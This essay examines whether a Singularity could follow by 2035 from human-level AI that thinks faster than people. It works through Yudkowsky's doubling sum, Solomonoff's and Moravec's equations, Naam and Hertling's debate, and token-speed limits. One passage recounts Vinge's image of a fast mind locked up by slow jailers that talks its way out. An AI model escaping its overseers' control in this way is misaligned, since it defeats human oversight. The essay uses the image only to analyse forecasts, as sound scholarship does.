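# Could a Singularity happen around 2035 if human-level AI thinks much faster than people?

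## What the claim says and what it requires

The technological singularity, or Singularity, is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence (AI) drives change faster than people can follow. Most versions of the idea begin with a machine more intelligent than any human, but one version begins with an AI that is about as capable as a skilled person and thinks many times faster. Its supporters expect AI companies to use such a system for AI research, where its speed would shorten the wait for an improved successor, and the successor's speed would shorten the wait for the next. They argue that if the first such system came around 2030, a Singularity could follow by the end of 2035, about nine years from now.

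The argument concludes that if human-level AI arrives around 2030 and thinks much faster than people, then a Singularity by 2035 is plausible. A forecast that a Singularity will come by 2035 is a much stronger claim, because it also requires both conditions to be met. Someone can accept the conditional claim and reject the forecast, as Chalmers (2010) roughly did in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of the idea. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it reasonable to expect machines smarter than the smartest human within years of its arrival.

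Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and, if it does, a 50% chance of leading to a Singularity within five years. Together, these give a 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, chance of a Singularity by the end of 2035 by that route. The possibility that human-level AI arrives after 2030 but leads to a Singularity more quickly would add a little. The forecaster finds the date plausible but would still bet against it. Transpolitica's *The question of urgency*, a futurist group's case for early preparation, uses "credible" in much the same way. It describes scenarios in which artificial general intelligence (AGI, or roughly human-level AI) arrives as early as 2030 and far more capable systems appear very shortly afterwards. It adds that these scenarios are not necessarily the most likely, but that nobody can easily rule them out.

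### Good's explosion and Vinge's word

The idea behind the Singularity is older than the name. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965), a statistician, imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

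The mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "singularity" in human history, in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recorded in 1958, but he seems to have meant ordinary technical progress. The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge tied the word to superhuman minds, first in a 1983 article and then in the essay that made it famous, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). The essay draws an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that run such simulations much faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and us. Speed was thus part of the idea early on, although Vinge held that superhuman intelligence was its essence. He wrote that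 he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

The word "Singularity" later took on several meanings, three of which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky separated in an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). The strong form of "accelerating change", which he associated with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, is the claim that technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict when a given machine will arrive. Vinge's "event horizon" thesis is that nobody can predict what happens after smarter-than-human minds appear. The "intelligence explosion" is Good's feedback loop. Yudkowsky thought the mild forms of the three were compatible but the strong forms contradicted each other, because anyone who extends today's curves past the arrival of superhuman AI is denying that the feedback loop would change them. People who argue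 for 2035 commonly combine accelerating change with an intelligence explosion, using trends to predict when human-level AI will arrive and then expecting feedback to break those trends.

### Two senses of "Singularity"

*Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects claims that the Singularity has already begun. The founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors that the world entered it on 1 January 2026, and both Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman have said that we are in it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity only "in the foothills". Stripe's evidence included a 50% rise in new sign-ups and a doubling of company formations through one of its products. This is remarkable growth for a payments company, but it is far from evidence of the machine Good described.

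The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined "Singularity". In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he went through several candidate definitions and found that none had been met. For instance, people can still switch the systems off and have not merged with them. His complaint about definitions is fair whether or not his verdict is right, because a dated claim needs an event that people could see happen or fail to happen, and they use "Singularity" for two quite different events.

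In the narrow sense, a Singularity means AI progress becoming so fast that years of advances take months or less. Researchers usually call this an intelligence explosion. If progress ran ten times faster than today, a year's worth of advances at today's pace would take about five weeks. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, but acknowledge that there is still no precise test for when such an explosion has begun.

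In the broad sense, a Singularity is very rapid change across science, technology and the economy as a whole, driven by AI beyond human ability. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, came close to this meaning in a lecture to the International Monetary Fund in October. In *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, Clark (2026) described the Singularity as AI drastically speeding up overall scientific and technical progress until humans struggle to keep up. He offered AI's recent work in mathematics, biology and laboratory robotics as evidence that it had started.

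Clark also signed the paper by Chan and colleagues, which appeared a month before his lecture and reported that the gains from automating AI research had not yet reached the level needed to trigger an intelligence explosion. He need not have changed his mind in between, because the paper is about AI speeding up its own development, while the lecture is about the start of a wider acceleration in science, and saying that something has "begun" is a weaker claim than saying it has "arrived".

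How much wider change would count as a Singularity is subjective. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reported an extreme scenario that Clark cited from Anthropic's economists, in which American output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030, or a little over 9% a year. China's economy grew about that fast for three decades after 1980, though largely by catching up with technology that others had invented. Such growth would be extraordinary for the United States, but it would not by itself show that events were moving too fast for people to understand.

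A Singularity could happen in the narrow sense without happening in the broad sense. Suppose that in 2034 an AI company's automated researchers make ten years of AI progress, measured at the pace of 2026, in twelve months. The resulting systems are superhuman at most intellectual work. They propose new drugs, a much better battery and a new way of making chips. At the end of 2035 the drugs are in their first trials with patients, the battery maker is waiting for a supplier to open a mine, and the chip factory is still under construction. The economy has grown by 4%. Chan and colleagues write that even generally superhuman AI might not accelerate technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time.

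### Human level, at a higher speed

Human-level AI is a system that can do any intellectual task a skilled person can, about as well, whatever its speed. A system that wins mathematics prizes but cannot run a long research project without going astray does not meet this definition. Others define the threshold differently. Chalmers required only a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March that he believed AGI had effectively been achieved already. Predicted dates for AGI can therefore be compared only when they use comparable definitions. Shivam also notes that writers usually treat AGI as a milestone on the way to a Singularity, which is also its role in the claim about 2035.

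The claim adds speed to human-level intelligence. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind run fast "weak superhumanity". He asked readers to picture themselves locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year of thought would take about half a minute of the jailers' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually talk his way out. But he also asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. Speed lets a mind do more of what it can already do, so the argument for 2035 depends on human researchers already being able to improve AI. A fast equivalent of them would then need no new kind of insight to begin.

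Chalmers also treats speed and intelligence as independent. He distinguishes a "speed explosion", in which faster machines design still faster machines, from Good's intelligence explosion, and either could happen without the other. The idea of a speed explosion goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and Yudkowsky stated it briefly in 1996. In the idealised mathematics, combining the two explosions can make both speed and intelligence infinite within a few years. This is physically impossible, but neither the narrow nor the broad sense requires it.

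An AI's speed has to be measured by how long it takes to finish a task, rather than how fast it produces text. Its speed advantage is the hours a skilled person needs for the task divided by the hours the AI needs to do it equally well. If an engineer takes 40 hours to find and fix a fault and the AI takes two, its advantage is 20. If the AI's first two-hour attempt produces a plausible but wrong fix and it needs nine more attempts of the same length, it takes 20 hours in total and the advantage is only two.

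Making workers faster also has a different effect from adding more of them. More workers can share parallel steps, but only faster workers can shorten serial steps, which must follow one another. If a project has a 30-week chain of serial steps followed by 300 person-weeks of independent tests, ten people need 60 weeks to finish it. A hundred people need 33, and a thousand still need slightly more than 30, because extra people can't shorten the chain. Ten workers who are ten times as fast would finish everything in six weeks, provided that every step consists of thinking.

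Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI reaches expert level in AI research at today's running costs, a single leading developer's present computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. This estimate measures total output, not how soon any one of those researchers would finish a series of steps that each depend on the last. They also warn that some problems "must be solved in sequence".

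### The date as a sum

The date of a Singularity is the date human-level AI arrives plus the lag between that arrival and a Singularity in the stated sense. If human-level AI arrives at the end of 2030, a five-year lag leads to a Singularity at the end of 2035. Arrival at the end of 2033 with a two-year lag gives the same date. Chalmers built his timetable the same way, on a coarser scale. He added the time until human-level AI ("before long"), the time from then until AI beyond the cleverest human ("soon after"), and the time from then until superintelligence ("soon after" that).

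Forecasts with similar starting dates can differ widely in the lag before a Singularity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of Kurzweil's 2005 book, gives his dates as 2029 for a machine able to pass a Turing test, that is, to pass for human in conversation, and around 2045 for a Singularity, a lag of about 16 years. The early scenario that Transpolitica describes has nearly the same starting date and hardly any lag. Some of the difference comes from the definitions, since a Turing test is a lower bar than human-level AI and Kurzweil's Singularity includes people merging with machines. Most people who argue about 2035 argue about the starting date, but the lag can change the answer just as much.

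The lag also depends on which sense of "Singularity" is meant. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes feedback through software, chip technology and chip production. Software has the shortest delays because each new round only requires training new models. Chip production has the longest because someone must build factories. A narrow Singularity that runs on software alone could therefore come years before a broad one. It could even begin before human-level AI as defined above. Chan and colleagues think that companies may well automate AI research before most other work, since it is largely digital and has clear measures of success.

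### The five conditions

For human-level AI to lead to a Singularity by 2035 along the route that the claim describes, five things have to hold.

1. Human-level AI arrives by about the early 2030s. Arrival at the end of 2032 would leave three years for everything else.

2. It has a large speed advantage at an affordable cost. A single fast copy that ties up a whole data centre would replace few researchers, so a developer must be able to run many fast copies at once.

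3. Research speeds up with thinking. Researchers also wait for computing time, for experiments and for training runs, which can last three months or more. What counts is the research speed-up: how many times faster research advances with AI than it would with human researchers alone. It has to stay large after all the waiting.

4. The gains compound. Each improved system must hasten the next by enough to outrun the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Without that, research makes one jump to a higher speed and then holds steady or slows down.

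5. For a Singularity in the broad sense, the physical economy follows within a few years. Laboratories, factories, power supplies and the bodies that approve new products would all have to move far faster than they do now. A narrow Singularity can do without this condition.

All five assume that people keep building AI. Chalmers qualified every step of his argument with "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, a lack of will, and deliberate prevention. An unconditional forecast has to put a probability on these defeaters, while a conditional claim can assume they don't occur. AI researchers are now considering deliberate intervention too. Shivam reports that in July 2026, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked governments to prepare tools for slowing frontier AI development in case it ever needs slowing.

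## The argument that faster thinkers would shorten the timeline

The idea that a fast human-level AI could bring on a Singularity within a few years goes back to a short calculation about computers. The best-known version is in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity". Papworth (2005) quotes its central passage in a blog post, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Yudkowsky first observes that computing speed doubles every two years, then restates this as every two years of work, and finally as every two "subjective" years, meaning years as the researchers themselves experience them. For human researchers, these are equivalent, but for an AI that thinks twice as fast as a person, two subjective years pass in one calendar year.

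### Two years, then one, then six months

Suppose that AIs which think exactly as fast as people take over all the work of improving computers at the start of 2031. After two years they have doubled computing speed. They move onto the new machines, where they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them one calendar year. The one after that takes six months, and the next takes three. The total is

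2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years.

The sum never passes four years because each doubling takes half of the remaining time. The first doubling takes two years and leaves two, and the second takes one year and leaves one. In this calculation, computing speed becomes infinite at the start of 2035.

Little of this would look like a Singularity until late. At the start of 2034, three years in, the AIs would think only four times as fast as people. They would reach sixteen times in October of that year and a thousand times about a day and a half before the end, when they would be designing a generation of computers in a day or two. The last part of this curve is not believable, but AI research running even twenty times faster than today would already be a Singularity in the narrow sense.

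The figure of four years also relies on the simplification that the AIs keep their old speed until they finish an entire doubling. If they could use each small improvement as soon as they made it, the other assumptions would give 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years.

### Harder doublings and faster starts

Yudkowsky was already defending the argument on a futurist mailing list in November 1996. Robin Hanson, then at Caltech, had pointed out that becoming smarter might get harder so quickly that smarter minds would take longer to make each improvement. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re*, answered that extra intelligence was unnecessary. He argued that if computing power doubled every two subjective years, it would outpace the difficulty of any task, however steeply that difficulty rose. Hanson (1996), in *Re*, replied the next day that computing power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed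 a more detailed argument for the claim that computing power doubles every two subjective years.

Hanson's second point is the stronger one, because doubling the speed of computers is itself a task that can get harder. A small change to the sum makes room for this. Let s be the AIs' speed advantage at the start, and let each doubling need d times as much work as the one before. The first doubling takes 2/s years. The second needs d times the work from researchers who are twice as fast, so it takes d/2 times as long, and the same ratio applies at every later step. If d is below 2, the total is

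(2/s) / (1 − d/2) years.

| Speed advantage at the start | Each doubling needs the same work (d = 1) | Each doubling needs half as much again (d = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 4 years | 8 years |
| s = 10 | 0.4 years, or about 5 months | 0.8 years, or about 10 months |

If the AI starts at human speed in 2031, the extra difficulty moves the end date from 2035 to 2039. If it starts ten times faster, the end date moves from the spring of 2031 to the autumn. With the tenfold start, d could be as high as 1.9 and the sum would still be four years.

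When d equals 2, the added difficulty exactly cancels the added speed, and every doubling takes 2/s years. Above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last. The sum has no finite limit in either case, but that does not by itself rule out a Singularity. At d = 2, an AI that started at ten times human speed would double computing speed about every ten weeks and make it a thousand times faster in two years. The same gain would take a little under seven years at d = 2.5 and nearly 23 at d = 3. An AI that started at human speed would need 20 years even at d = 2. Whether a Singularity could happen by a date as close as 2035 can therefore depend as much on the starting speed as on whether the sum has a finite limit.

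Vinge expected self-aware machines to arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain, because the software would take many false starts. He thought it far-fetched that anyone would build a human-equivalent mind on weaker hardware and accept that it would be slow. If he was right that the hardware would come first, the first human-level AI could have computing power to spare, and its developers could use some of it to run the system faster than a person thinks.

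### Solomonoff's budget and Moravec's exponent

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked out a version of the feedback loop eleven years before Yudkowsky's essay. His version adds researchers instead of speeding them up. He estimated that at most several thousand people were responsible for progress in computer science. Once someone had built a machine with human problem-solving ability, he thought it would take little more than ten years to build ten thousand copies, roughly matching that community. The cost of computing was halving about every four years when he wrote. With twice as many researchers, half of them artificial, he expected it to halve every two years.

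He wrote this as a pair of equations. Let c be the size of the research community, human and artificial, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. If R is the rate of spending on AI researchers, then

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac,

where A is (ln 2)/4, the value that makes computing power per dollar double every four years while the community stays at its original size. Spending buys researchers, researchers make computing cheaper, and cheaper computing means that the same spending buys more researchers. Any positive R sends c to infinity in a finite time. An R of 1 means that one year's spending, at the starting prices, buys machines equal to the entire human community, and Solomonoff calculated that infinity would then come after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it would take about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Cutting the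 budget a hundredfold delays the result less than fivefold, because most of the growth comes from falling costs.

Solomonoff's worked example ends close to 2035. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring this down to $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" in about 11 years, or around 2036. This gives the date little support, because the spending figure was only an illustration and the other inputs were uncertain. In an afterthought, he wrote that his estimate of the cost of a brain might be three to ten times too low, although he thought he had overestimated the machine needed to match the whole research community by at least as much. His timeline also required someone to develop a general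 theory of problem solving first, which he thought might take one to 50 years. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down before that point, and instead expected a research community at least a hundred times larger.

Solomonoff's equations assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. This overestimates progress if much of the work has to be done in sequence. Solomonoff thought the assumption was more likely to underestimate it, because human scientists can share ideas only through language, which carries little information at a time, while the parts of one large machine would have rapid and fully detailed access to each other. He therefore expected a machine n times as powerful to be much more than n times as productive.

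In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) asked how far one can weaken such assumptions and still get an infinity. He began by assuming that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed. Speed then grows exponentially, as it had in the past, if people add knowledge at a steady pace, but it becomes infinite in a finite time if computers add knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. Speed also becomes infinite in the mixed case he thought most realistic, where people keep working at the same pace while computers gradually overtake them.

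That mixed case suggests that AIs need not take over research all at once, which matters for the claim about 2035. But it adds the human and machine contributions together, so the machines can carry on alone once the human contribution becomes negligible. If research needed human work at every step, people would limit its pace however fast the machines became.

Moravec admitted that his starting assumption was "surely too optimistic". A new discovery often replaces an older one instead of multiplying its effect, and searching a growing stock of knowledge may take more computing. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) reduced the question to a single number, p, by assuming that speed grows at a rate proportional to its current value raised to the power p. When p is 1, growth is exponential. For any p above 1, speed becomes infinite after 1/(p − 1) units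 of time. In the chip example the unit is the 2.9 years found above, so p = 2 gives 2.9 years, p = 1.1 gives 29 years, and p = 1.01 gives 290 years.

The exponent p is another way of writing d, the factor by which the work needed grows with each doubling. If researchers use every improvement immediately, p equals 2 − log₂ d. Yudkowsky's original sum, with d = 1, has an exponent of 2. A d of 1.5 gives about 1.4, and a d of 2 gives exactly 1. Proving that the exponent is above 1 would prove very little about 2035, because the explosion could still be too slow to happen by then. Moravec also found equations whose solutions grow far faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite, so a mathematical singularity and steady growth are not the only possibilities.

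### Faster without being cleverer

None of these sums requires the later AIs to be more intelligent than the first. Chalmers added intelligence to Yudkowsky's version by supposing that each machine produces a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten rounds, the machines would be about a thousand times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent, if one can measure intelligence on such a scale. He thought human brains were unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so both speed and intelligence might go far beyond ours in a fairly short time.

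Whether more speed would look like more intelligence depends on what else speeds up, as the AI researcher Marcus Hutter discussed in a 2012 reply to Chalmers. If a simulated society ran a thousand times faster, including its laboratories and weather, its members would notice nothing unusual. An outside observer would see the same history unfold sooner, but no one in it would be cleverer. If only the minds sped up, they would have much longer to think before each move and would often act more intelligently. The 2035 date is on the outside observer's calendar, so a fast society of ordinary researchers would be enough, provided that everything they needed was fast as well.

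There is also historical evidence that progress can accelerate without any change in thinking speed. A contributor quoted in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* objected that progress sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, while the "processors" responsible for it, human brains, ran no faster. Another replied that Vinge was probably thinking of simulation on an unprecedented scale, which might have little effect until it passed some threshold. The objection shows that other factors, presumably including larger populations and accumulated knowledge, can drive a great deal of progress, and a model based only on thinking speed omits them. Because nobody had faster brains during that period, it does not show that they would have made no difference.

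### What the sum takes for granted

The four-year sum assumes that progress in hardware depends only on how much thinking researchers do. Leitl (1996), in *Re*, disputed this in the same mailing-list exchange. He wrote that even then computing power did not double smoothly and memory bandwidth was hardly rising. He expected parallel machines to bring a jump, followed by a halt at the limits of the optical process that prints circuits on chips, until a new technology arrived. Faster thinking might bring that technology sooner, but new technologies would not necessarily keep arriving after the same number of subjective years.

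The sum also assumes that AIs do all the work. In the later essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if engineers at the chip maker Intel had to use computers from 1998, or received computers from 2018 that they could use but not study. He thought it would be very wrong to expect the old computers to slow progress to its 1998 pace. Engineers still do much of the thinking themselves, and a faster computer doesn't make them think faster. Research therefore speeds up in proportion to computer speed only if the computers also do the research.

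Even a small amount of essential human work changes the result. Suppose people must do a tenth of the work in each doubling, at human speed. Then each doubling takes at least about ten weeks, however fast the AIs become, and the total time grows without limit as the doublings continue. A process that began at the start of 2031 would still reach a thousandfold gain after 5.6 years, in the second half of 2036.

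Finally, the steps in the sum shrink towards zero length. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time, the length of one trip round the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. Real steps have a minimum length because researchers have to wait for experiments or factories. If no generation of computers could take less than three months, the AIs would reach a thousandfold gain in the spring of 2036, which hardly affects the claim about 2035. If none could take less than a year, they would reach it at the start of 2042, too late for the claim unless a much smaller gain were enough.

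Yudkowsky soon stopped defending the sum as a forecast. In *Re* (1998), he described it as an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument. He wrote that it was not plausible as an actual scenario, because nothing justified continuing the doublings for ever or assuming that AIs would have the same abilities and doubling time as people. He still thought it useful as a "least-case argument", because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence. He guessed that the Singularity would come between an hour and a year after the creation of an AI with superhuman scientific abilities.

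But a conservative estimate would leave out only things that speed up the process. This one also leaves out the factories, the rising difficulty and the human share of the work, all of which would slow it down. The four-year lag comes from one convenient choice of numbers, and the same assumptions allow both shorter and longer lags.

### The failed date of 2021

The 1996 essay also gave a date. In the passage Papworth quotes, it takes current computing speeds, the current doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power, and concludes that "the numbers match in: 2021". It is not entirely clear whether this is when the loop ends or when computers catch up with the brain. Chalmers read it as a prediction of a Singularity by 2021. On that reading, with doublings every two years, human-level AI should have existed by about 2017.

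The prediction failed because no AI had taken over the whole work of designing better computers by 2021, so the loop never started. An estimate of the brain's processing power can at best indicate when the hardware will be powerful enough. To turn this into an arrival date for human-level AI, Yudkowsky had to assume that suitable software would be ready at about the same time. Chalmers thought software was the biggest bottleneck and hardware trends were therefore a poor guide. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also compared computers with brains in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, but he dealt separately with how researchers might create the software.

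By 2010, when Chalmers wrote, Yudkowsky's essay was labeled "obsolete" and Yudkowsky no longer endorsed its date or its argument from hardware trends. The failure of the 2021 prediction is a good reason to distrust arrival dates based on hardware alone, but it isn't evidence for or against a rapid loop after arrival. Someone who expects human-level AI around 2030 because of what current systems can do avoids Yudkowsky's mistake about arrival but still has to defend the loop.

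### Naam and Hertling on 2035 to 2040

In 2014 two science fiction writers, Ramez Naam and William Hertling, argued over how close the Singularity was. Naam, the sceptic, estimated that a supercomputer able to simulate an entire human brain at the speed of a real one would be on the market by roughly 2035 to 2040. He also accepted that faster computers would then let the simulated brain run faster than a biological one. But his estimate was only for the hardware, and he argued that the Singularity was further away than it appeared.

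His main reason was that designing intelligence probably gets harder very quickly. Suppose the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence being created. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a machine only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70% as intelligent as itself. If we count intelligence simply as research speed, this corresponds to d = 4 in the formula above, and each doubling would take twice as long as the last. This example assumes that level of difficulty. Naam's evidence came from fields such as computational chemistry, where trillions of times more computing power per dollar has not made the hard problems easy, and improving AI may or may not be like that.

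Hertling quoted Naam's estimate in support of an earlier Singularity, but he agreed that an AI would not race ahead within days or weeks. He imagined an AI that ran on 10,000 computers and had to test 1,000 ideas for improving itself, each requiring ten hours of training and two of checking. Without spare computers to run the tests in parallel, testing them all would take 1.4 years. Thinking faster would not shorten that time, although faster computers would.

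Hertling expected a slower change that required no feedback. If computing power kept doubling every 18 months, an AI that first needed 10,000 computers would need 100 after ten years and one after twenty. People could then run an enormous number of copies, or run one copy up to 10,000 times faster. He thought a civilisation of fast AIs twenty years after the first AI would be a Singularity, even if no AI ever designed a cleverer successor. He conceded that Naam might be right and that a Singularity could be a hundred years away.

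Neither of them predicted a Singularity between 2035 and 2040. If Naam's supercomputer arrived on schedule, came with working software and started Yudkowsky's four-year loop at human speed, the loop would finish between 2039 and 2044. Replacing the loop with Hertling's twenty years would move the date to between 2055 and 2060.

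## How fast a human-level AI could think

Yudkowsky's sum comes to four years if the AIs start at human speed and about five months if they start ten times faster. Some writers expect AIs to be much more than ten times faster than people, because electronic parts work millions of times faster than brain cells.

### The ten-million-fold gap

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* compares the speeds of brains and computers. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs through about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while light, which can carry signals between the parts of a computer, travels 2.5 million times as fast. Bostrom calls a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster, a "speed superintelligence". At ten thousand times human speed, it could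 write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do nearly a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

These ratios compare components, but a thought takes many steps. The brain's neurons, about 86 billion of them, all work at once, whereas a computer has to fetch a large model from memory and work through it layer by layer. A language model that writes 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, on chips that run at two billion cycles a second, uses 20 million cycles per token. Bostrom's ratios would equal the speed advantage only if a machine could follow the brain's sequence of steps and finish each one in a single cycle. Nobody knows how to build that machine, and while the ratios give a rough ceiling on its speed, they are of very little use for estimating the speed of systems that might exist in 2030.

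### One token at a time

If human-level AI arrives around 2030, it will probably be developed from today's language models. Most of these models predict each token from the text so far. Each prediction requires the previous token, so the model has to produce a long chain of reasoning one token at a time, however many chips the developer owns.

To produce each token, the chips must also read the relevant weights, which are among the billions of learned numbers that make up the model, from memory. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, a rough calculation from a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion weights per token. If a model uses 100 billion, stored as one byte each, and runs on eight chips that can each read three trillion bytes a second, reading the weights once takes about four milliseconds. This limits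 the model to around 240 tokens a second. The arithmetic would take less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the chips spend nearly all their time waiting for memory.

Companies avoid this waste by serving many users in one batch, since the chips can read the weights once and use them for everybody. But the chips must also read a separate store of intermediate results for each user's text so far. With 100 users and a billion bytes for each, the chips must read twice as much data, and every user gets about 120 tokens a second, or 12,000 in total. A single user with the same eight chips would get twice the speed, but each token would cost about 50 times as much.

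Spreading the model over more chips shortens the reading time, but the chips then have to exchange partial results in every layer. If a model has 100 layers, with two exchanges in each and ten microseconds per exchange, communication alone takes two milliseconds per token, which limits the model to 500 tokens a second however many chips it uses.

Engineers have ways around these limits. Cerebras and Groq make chips that keep weights in memory beside the processors, which holds less but is much faster to read. Another method uses a small model to guess several tokens ahead, so that the large model can check them all at once. Neither removes the wait before the model starts writing, while it reads its instructions and any documents. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* measured that wait in four models. In two versions of GPT-5.6, each extra stretch of text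 added more delay than the last, while in two Claude models each added about the same delay. This difference would matter for an AI researcher that had to reread months of project notes.

### Output speeds beside human ones

LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, at 97 tokens a second and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 143. Er (2026), writing for Cerebras in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, reports that the company's specialised chips run OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second. She puts this at 11 times the speed of Claude Fable 5 and five times that of Claude Opus 4.8 in its fast mode, which implies about 68 and 150 tokens a second for those models. The Cerebras figures are the vendor's own, for a service that only selected customers could use at first.

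Smaller models reach the highest speeds. Hart (2026), in *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4*, gives up to 3,431 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on Groq's chips and 2,100 to 2,500 for Llama 3.3 70B on the latest Cerebras machine. In one edition of the *LLM Leaderboard* by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, the two fastest models, Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5, were not among the most capable.

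People speak at about 150 words a minute and read silently at about 240, or about three and five tokens a second. How fast they think is harder to estimate. Epoch AI uses 380 words a minute, a little over eight tokens a second. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, bases his figure roughly on a person's internal monologue. His 2024 essay *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, uses 100 tokens a minute, which is less than two a second and slower than speech.

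| System | Tokens per second | Multiple of human thought, at 380 words a minute | Multiple of human thought, at 100 tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97 | 12 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 90 | 450 |
| Llama 3.3 70B on Cerebras | 2,100–2,500 | 250–300 | 1,260–1,500 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq | up to 3,431 | 410 | 2,060 |

The components differ in speed by a factor of ten million, but by Epoch AI's rate for human thought, an ordinary frontier model thinks only about twelve times as fast as a person. Aschenbrenner's rate makes that figure nearly five times larger for the same model. Both rates are rough guides at best, because much of human thought isn't in words.

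Faster output also costs more. When Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the software developer Simon Willison noted that output on long inputs would soon cost $225 per million tokens, six times the ordinary price of $37.50.

### From tokens to finished tasks

Besides its output speed, a model's speed advantage depends on how much it has to write, how long it waits for tools and people, and how often it fails. Let H be the time a skilled person needs, N the number of tokens in one attempt, v the output speed, w the waiting time per attempt, and p the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent and someone catches every failure, then on average

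speed advantage = pH / (N/v + w).

Epoch AI reports that in tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At 100 tokens a second, 100,000 tokens take 17 minutes, which makes the model 3.6 times as fast as the person. A million tokens take nearly three hours, so the person finishes first. At 750 tokens a second, the model would be between 2.7 and 27 times as fast. These figures assume that the model never waits and always succeeds. If it succeeds half the time, its speed relative to the person falls by half.

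Models of similar ability can differ greatly in how much they write. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored the same on its general index in September, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 78,000. At equal output speeds, Astra would finish writing in about a third of the time. A newer edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* ranks models by minutes per task, which is much more relevant here, but calculating a model's speed advantage also requires the time a person takes.

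On hard tasks, a model's failures matter more than how fast it writes. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 could not complete some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Its speed gave it no advantage on those problems. A model that needs help also has to wait for a person. The investor Tomasz Tunguz relays OpenAI's finding that, over six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. An agent that gets stuck at 6 p.m. and waits for help until 9 a.m. loses 15 hours, however fast it writes.

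### The port of Bun

A software project from May shows how these factors combine. Bun is a popular program for running and packaging JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. He ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. The copies worked in small groups, in which one wrote code, two looked for faults and another applied the corrections. By the end, the new version passed the entire test suite on all six platforms. Sumner guessed that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

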